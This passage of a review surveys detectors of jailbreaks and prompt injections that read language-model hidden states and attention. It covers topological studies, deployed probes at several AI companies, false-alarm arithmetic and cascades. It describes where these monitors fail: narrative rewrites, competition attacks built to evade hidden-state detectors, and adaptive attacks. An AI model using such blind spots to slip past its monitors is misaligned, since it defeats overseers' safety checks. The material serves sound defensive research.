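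These perfect scores are for groups of 4,096 prompts, which are much easier to classify than the single prompts a runtime detector has to judge. Suppose the average of some measurement is only a tenth of a standard deviation higher for attacks. A threshold halfway between the two averages would classify about 52% of single prompts correctly. Averaging over 4,096 prompts divides the random variation by √4,096, or 64, so the same threshold would classify more than 99.9% of groups correctly. The test groups were also not independent of the training groups. Drawing 64 groups of 4,096 takes about 262,000 states, several times the size of the whole dataset, so the training and test groups must have shared many prompts.

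Ordinary linear classifiers did almost as well on single prompts. In Mistral 7B, a logistic regression on the states themselves was 87% accurate at layer 1, 99.5% at layer 8 and 100% at layers 16, 24 and 32. Fay and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to understand how attacks change a model's states. Analyzing one group took about 37 seconds on a data-center graphics processor, which would be too slow to check every prompt.

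They also examined injections from a public competition, some of which contestants had designed to evade a detector based on hidden states. In one layer of Mistral 7B, the attack states formed 4 loops and the clean states formed 12. However, the method starts with one cluster per point and recorded 50 clusters for the attacks and 64 for the clean prompts, so the attack group seems to have had fewer points. That could account for some of the difference in loops. The comparison also doesn't give a detection rate.

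Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues applied persistent homology to attention maps in *The Shape of Vulnerability* (2026), a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference. They treated two tokens as close when they attended strongly to each other, then looked for loops among the tokens of a prompt. They tested six small models, including BERT and DistilGPT2, mainly at layer 6, with 20 to 50 prompts per condition. The adversarial prompts began with text meant to make a model underperform or follow a malicious instruction.

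The attention maps of clean and adversarial prompts differed in shape, most of all in CodeBERT, a model trained on code. Some of the difference may come from length, because adding a prefix spreads attention over more tokens. The researchers did not build a detector, so there is no accuracy figure and no test on unseen attacks. The study shows how certain prefixes change attention but not that any attack worked, because its examples of harmful output are illustrations rather than actual responses, and most of the models are not designed to generate text.

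Both studies describe their result as "topological compression", but they found different changes. Under attack, loops appeared later and lasted longer in the hidden states that Fay and colleagues examined, but appeared earlier and disappeared sooner in the attention maps that Tsai and colleagues examined. Both results may be correct, since one study compared many prompts and the other compared tokens within a prompt, but they do not establish a common signature of attacks.

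### Probes in deployed systems

Several AI companies now use probes to monitor their models. Google drew on its findings for the probes it deployed in Gemini. OpenAI's monitoring system examines the model's internal activity at every token it generates and passes suspicious cases on for closer inspection, according to *Rogue AI Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to classify requests. The table shows error rates on short prompts.

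| Error | Averaging linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed plain requests for cyberattacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed requests altered with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed requests rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flagged ordinary harmless prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

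The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. The two can also be combined in a cascade, which uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and otherwise sends the prompt to the language model. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either component alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

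Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers that processed text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that combines such classifiers with a linear probe on the states of Claude Sonnet 4, and reports that the combination is more robust and costs less to run. The researchers compared classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They found that a probe and a text classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two text classifiers.

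The most detailed recent figures come from Reflection AI's *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which describes a probe built for the company's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each token's score also depends on earlier tokens. The researchers trained it on more than a million passages from 52,387 conversations, with labels from a language model.

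Labeling passages rather than whole conversations taught the probe to locate harm. Probes trained with one label per conversation were slightly better at recognizing that a conversation contained harm but much worse at locating it. Location matters because a harmful request may be followed by a refusal, which a monitor should not block.

The researchers set two thresholds, chosen to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new data, the probe flagged the following shares:

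| | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Conversations with harmful passages | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmless conversations in the main test | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmless coding sessions from another dataset | 0.09% | 0.56% |

At the 5% threshold, Kimi K3, a language model used as a text monitor, flagged only 72.7% of the harmful passages but 92.6% of the conversations that contained them. The probe's main advantage was therefore locating the harmful passages within conversations. On isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

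The probe does little arithmetic, but it slows the service because the system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same graphics processors as the model reduced output by 4.8% and increased the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by 0.6%.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

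A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. It finds 99 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 is real. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless prompt in 10,000.

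If the Reflection AI probe screened a million conversations, of which 100 were attacks and the rest resembled the harmless coding sessions, the 5% threshold would catch about 94 attacks and raise 5,600 false alarms. The 1% threshold would catch about 80 and raise 900. If the harmless conversations resembled those in the main test instead, the false alarms would rise to about 54,000 and 9,800 respectively, so a false-alarm rate means little without a description of the harmless conversations used to measure it.

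A cascade helps because the second detector only checks the prompts that the first one flagged. In the first example, suppose the second detector also catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 98 attacks and 100 false alarms remain flagged. If both detectors make the same mistakes, the second removes almost none of the false alarms. Probes and text classifiers tend to make different errors, which makes them useful to combine in a cascade.

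The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. Blocking the answers would inconvenience about 10,000 users in the first example, while sending the prompts to a second detector takes only some computing time. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as the rate of missed attacks.

### What successful detection implies

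If a probe can separate successful jailbreaks from harmless prompts at some layer, the two groups have not merged there. The model still has information that distinguishes them, so the refusal mechanism must be using the wrong information or responding to it incorrectly. At most, this is a partial collision, in which the jailbreaks nearly match harmless prompts in the information the refusal mechanism uses but not in the information the probe uses.

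A test of the Reflection AI probe supports this account. Alfano and colleagues took an automated attacker's successful attacks on Beam and replayed them with the probe in place. At the 5% threshold, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe therefore caught about 93% of the successful attacks, most of them before the answer began. This suggests that Beam's states usually contained signs of an attack when the model went on to comply.

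Those signs may have reflected the attacks' style rather than their harmfulness. The probe's training data included other attacks from Gray Swan, the company that built the attacker, so the probe could have recognized the unusual wording even if the harmful content had become indistinguishable from harmless content. To test this, researchers could put harmful and harmless requests into the same jailbreak wording and check whether the probe still separates them.

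A probe at a different token or in a later layer may detect a difference even when the refusal mechanism receives nearly identical states. Zhao and colleagues found that signs of harm can be clearest at an earlier token than the one where refusal forms. The signs can also appear only in later layers, as with Doublespeak. To show that the refusal mechanism could have used the difference, researchers would have to measure it at the token and layer where the mechanism acts.

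A probe's failure is equally limited as evidence. The averaging probe for Gemini missed nearly all harmful requests in long prompts, but a different probe on the same model found most of them.

### What detectors miss

In a complete collision, two inputs produce exactly the same states, so no detector that uses only those states can tell the inputs apart, however well it is trained. A detector that uses an earlier layer, the states of other tokens or the original text might still be able to.

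Near-collisions limit a linear probe in the same way as the output layer, except that the limit depends on the probe's weight vector instead of the difference between two output vectors. If the weight vector has length 10 and two states are 0.01 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.1. A probe that gives one prompt a 50% probability of being harmful must then give the other a probability between 47.5% and 52.5%. Larger weights would increase the difference but also amplify rounding errors and irrelevant variation.

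Detectors can also depend too much on the style of the attacks in their training data. The averaging probe for Gemini missed 14% of plain harmful requests but 70% of similar requests altered by known jailbreaks. The probe that Google's researchers chose handled those jailbreaks well but still missed 42% of requests rewritten as narratives. Good results on one family of attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch another.

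Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
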